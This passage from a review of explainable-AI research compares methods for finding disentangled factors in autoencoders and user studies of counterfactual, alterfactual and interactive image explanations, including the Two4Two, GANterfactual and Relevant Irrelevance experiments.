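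The researchers confirmed the theory on two sets of simple pictures. In the first, three bars changed brightness and a fourth moved up and down, so each factor affected different pixels, but all the effects were equally strong. DMA recovered the factors perfectly and IMA failed. In the second, a single bar changed colour, width and position, so the factors affected overlapping pixels, and only IMA succeeded.

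They then used 3D Shapes, the set of computer-generated room images on which Parafita and Vitrià had tested their method. They selected images so that two of the six factors were correlated, trained four kinds of autoencoder and searched each one's latent code for directions that matched the factors. The table gives the results for correlated floor and background colours. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when each direction predicts exactly one factor and each factor has its own direction.

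| Autoencoder | Its own code | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| DipVAE | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Across these and two other correlated pairs of factors, DMA scored highest in 11 of 12 cases. The improvements were often small, and the factors remained partly mixed. Leemann and colleagues note that a perfect score is usually impossible here because the autoencoders do not store every factor along a straight direction.

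For a classifier's internal code, the better method depended on whether the factors were correlated. When they were uncorrelated, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37. With a fairly strong correlation between floor and background colour, ICA fell to 0.31 and DMA scored 0.39. An auditor without labels would not know whether the factors were correlated, and so would not know which method to trust.

DMA also found plausible directions in a classifier of bird photographs, including one that ran from mostly black birds to white ones. But these photographs have no known factors to score the directions against. Leemann and colleagues left open whether better-separated factors lead to better explanations.

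### Peekies and Stretchies

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested people with pictures of two invented animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended, while the other sits further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. The two ranges of leg positions overlap slightly, and legs in the overlap could belong to either animal. Two4Two, the software that draws the animals, also controls their colour, block shape and posture, and the background colour.

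The researchers gave the training pictures two biases. Among the ambiguous animals, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, so colour helped the classifier when the legs did not. The blocks tended to be cubes on obvious Peekies and spheres on obvious Stretchies, but their shape was unrelated to type among ambiguous animals. Posture and background were unrelated to type.

A classifier may not use every bias in its training data, so Sixt and colleagues changed one factor at a time and measured the effect on the classifier's score before its conversion to a probability. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in score changes explained by a straight-line relationship with the factor.

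| Factor | Decisions flipped | Median change in score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Block shape and bending flipped nearly the same share of decisions, but only shape moved the score in a consistent direction. The study therefore treated legs, colour and shape as relevant, and posture and background as irrelevant. This is a reasonable answer to which factors mattered most, but a factor treated as irrelevant could still change the decision for some pictures. Changing the background alone reversed 2.6% of the decisions.

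Each participant saw one of three displays:

- Sorted images, the baseline, showed 50 pictures in five columns, from those the classifier was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies.
- Counterfactual images showed the same animal changing step by step as its score rose. The classifier was an invertible network that turned an image into features z and computed the score w·z + b. The researchers added a multiple of w to z and ran the network backwards to get the new picture, so they needed no separate generator.
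- Concepts showed groups of pictures with highlighted regions, which an algorithm had found in one of the network's inner layers.

Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people online, 80 for each display, and trained them with short videos. They excluded people who had copied and pasted answers or seriously misunderstood the task, which left 192. Participants judged whether each factor was relevant to the system, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

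| Correct answers | Sorted images | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Animal colour | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | 81% | 85% | 32% |

Overall, counterfactual images did not do significantly better than the sorted images. They helped people find the legs and the colour bias, but also made them more likely to think that the background mattered. The researchers registered the overall comparisons in advance but not these single-factor comparisons, which they corrected for multiple testing.

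Counterfactual images did best on colour, the factor for which sorted images worked least well. Many people expected a relevant factor to separate the animals perfectly, so they dismissed colour when they saw both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies in the grid. *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier paper on the software, had reported the same difficulty. In its pilot study, 30 people viewed sorted images, and only 43% found the colour bias.

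The high score for block shape in the sorted images is less impressive than it looks, because shape was correlated with leg position in the data. Even if the classifier had ignored shape, cubes would have gathered on the Peeky side, and people would probably have wrongly called shape relevant. Sorted images show only correlation, which gave the right answer here because the classifier did use shape.

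The background errors came from slight entanglement. Of the 62 people who saw counterfactual images, 21 mentioned a change in the background, and 12 of those concluded that it was relevant. Sixt and colleagues measured the changes by training another network to estimate the factors from the images. The background had changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.66 for leg position, 0.62 for shape and 0.44 for colour. The most visible changes were also not always the most important, since shape changed more than colour but had less effect on the classifier.

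The concept display did worse than guessing. It often highlighted the whole animal, which, as one participant noted, could indicate its colour, shape or rotation.

### Pneumonia X-rays

Counterfactual images seemed to help far more in a medical study from the same year. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) used them to show people without medical training how a classifier distinguished normal chest X-rays from those with pneumonia. They made the images with a CycleGAN, which has two generators. One added signs of pneumonia and the other removed them, and they were trained so that applying one after the other would restore the original image.

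An ordinary CycleGAN learns how the two classes of images differ, not what the classifier responds to. Mertes and colleagues added a penalty for translated images that the classifier did not assign to the new class. With the penalty, 95% of the classifier's decisions flipped, up from 38%.

The study compared three groups, totalling 118 people. The first group saw counterfactual images. The second saw highlights from LIME, which marks the most important patches of an image, and the third saw highlights from LRP, which traces the classifier's output back through the network to individual pixels. Each person predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 X-rays, half of which it had got wrong. A slider blended each X-ray into its counterfactual image or highlighted version. Afterwards, participants described what they thought the classifier based its decisions on and answered questionnaires.

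The table shows how far the counterfactual group's average lay above those of the other groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's decisions | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what it looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Confidence in detecting pneumonia in future | 0.78 | 0.66 |
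| Trust in the system | 0.58 | no significant difference |

People in the counterfactual group were also less angry and more relaxed than those in the LRP group. The LIME group trusted the system about as much as the counterfactual group did but understood it less well, so trust is a poor guide to whether an explanation has worked.

### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, people did much better with counterfactual images than with highlighted regions. The disappointing result in the Two4Two study came from comparing counterfactual images with sorted images. *GANterfactual* did not make that comparison, and it had no group that saw X-rays without any explanation.

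The tasks also differed. A counterfactual X-ray nearly always belongs to the opposite class from the original. Someone who moves the slider and sees the lungs clear up can work out that the classifier reported pneumonia for the original, without knowing how it reached that decision. The images may therefore have given away the answers to the prediction task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study of 1,150 people that avoids this by showing explanations only while participants learn about the classifier, not during the test. The written descriptions in *GANterfactual* are less open to this problem, and the advantage there was about half as large.

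The tasks also differ in the number of factors. Pneumonia mostly appears in these X-rays as cloudiness in the lungs, so participants had one main change to notice. The generator also exaggerated the cloudiness, because it was trained to push the classifier towards complete certainty. With Peekies and Stretchies, participants had to judge five factors separately, some with weak effects. Mertes and colleagues expect their method to work best where texture matters more than the position of objects.

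The X-ray study also had no known answer, because its researchers did not measure what the classifier used. They gave points for mentioning cloudiness, which defined the pneumonia images in the dataset. Some people in the heatmap groups wrote that the classifier used the abdomen or the area around the lungs. They got no points for this, although a classifier can rely on such things. Sixt and colleagues, by contrast, had measured the effect of each factor before asking anyone about it.

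### Showing what does not matter

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) later ran a study with a control group, reported in *Relevant Irrelevance*. Besides counterfactual images, they tested alterfactual images, which change as much of the picture as possible while keeping it the same distance from the decision boundary. For a classifier of ankle boots and sneakers, an alterfactual image might change the colour of a boot and the width of its shaft. Such images resemble the "even if" statements of Darwiche and Hirth.

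The 131 participants saw no explanation, counterfactual images, alterfactual images or both kinds. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw only alterfactual images predicted the classifier's decisions better by 0.79 standard deviations, and those who saw both kinds by 0.97. Both groups also did better than people who saw only counterfactual images. The paper reports no significant advantage of counterfactual images alone over no explanation.

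None of the explanations significantly improved people's judgments about which features mattered. The control group already did well, perhaps because people know how boots differ from sneakers. Invented animals avoid this problem. The feature test is also weaker than the one in Two4Two because the researchers chose the "relevant" features partly by using LIME and another explanation method. They acknowledge that their choice may not have been completely accurate.

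An alterfactual image also shows only one combination of changes. If the changes to colour and shaft width pushed the score in opposite directions, they could cancel out, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that neither factor mattered.

### Letting users choose the factor

In all these studies, the researchers decided what the participants saw. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues propose that users should instead form their own hypothesis, edit the image to test it and watch the score. They cite the impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues as one reason not to rely on automatic latent directions. A person can inspect each edit and discard it if it also changed something else.

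Their tool combines the image under study with reference images. To test whether makeup matters, a user picks a similar face with more makeup and blends its code into some of the generator's layers. The tool requires no labelled data, unlike the method of Balakrishnan and colleagues.

The paper's examples show why a single edit can mislead. Heatmaps for a smile classifier marked the mouth, but closing an open mouth in two of the faces barely lowered the score. Adding makeup raised the score for some faces and lowered it for another. A classifier that told black-eyed Susans from sunflowers changed its decision on one picture when the flower's centre was made darker and slightly smaller. Other pictures showed that the centre's size alone did not determine the class.

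These are case studies, and the researchers did not test whether other people learned more with the tool. They warn that confirmation bias may persist, since users choose which edits to try and how to interpret them. Some edits also changed features they weren't meant to change. Darkening one person's skin and hair flipped the decision to "not smiling", but the edit also made the eyes slightly larger.

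In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people a simpler way to change images. Participants could change six parts of a bird through menus with two options each, for 64 possible images, and see how the prediction and its explanation changed. They also tried explanations they could not edit, and others that let them filter the information or display labels.

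Twenty participants found the edits useful for understanding the model's reasoning, and six used them to correct a misreading of another explanation. But 12 found them overwhelming, and 11 struggled to work out which edit had caused which change. Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the displays. The study used mock-up explanations and did not test whether participants could name the factors behind a real classifier's decisions.

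In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one part at a time and undid each edit before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that a tool could enforce this habit by preventing simultaneous edits. That would make the effect of each edit clearer, but it would keep people from finding any flip that takes two changes, such as leaf A's.

### Newer tests

Recent tests with known factors mostly examine methods rather than people. Li and colleagues built classifiers that relied on chosen attributes, and Xing and colleagues controlled how strongly an X-ray's view predicted disease. In 2026, Bender and colleagues added a measure for classifiers that use two known features. It is exp(−|ln r|), where r is the ratio of the explainer's use of one feature to its use of the other. The measure equals 1 if the explainer uses both equally and 0.5 if it uses either one twice as much as the other. It could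 expose a method that reports one shortcut and misses the other.

They also require a faithful counterfactual image to keep its new class under small realistic changes, and to differ from the original in the direction that most affects the classifier's local decision. An image can meet both conditions and still leave a viewer unsure which factor mattered, because the conditions concern only the image and the classifier.

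*DEXTER* (2025) presents a method that generates a written report on a classifier. The researchers trained one classifier with a gender bias and one without, then asked 100 online workers to rate how well each report reflected the presence or absence of the bias. This tests whether a report conveys a bias the researchers have already named, whereas participants in the Two4Two study had to work out the relevant factors from pictures.

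People can also make the altered images themselves. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) asked participants to use a simple tool to edit images that a classifier had got wrong, then compared their edits with the results of four automatic methods. The paper treats the human edits as "ground-truth explanations". The edits are a good record of what people expect an explanation to look like, but a classifier may respond to something nobody thought to edit.

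Testing people matters because a bad explanation can do harm. In 2025, Bender and colleagues adopted the principle, from 1993 research on expert systems, that a misleading explanation is worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* supports this principle with evidence that participants who saw uninformative explanations became worse at predicting the classifier's decisions.

The newer studies therefore don't overturn the Two4Two result. None of them repeats its test with images from diffusion or flow models, which might show relevant factors more clearly or add distracting changes. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, published in September 2026, likewise leaves for future work whether clinicians find its images useful for auditing a classifier.
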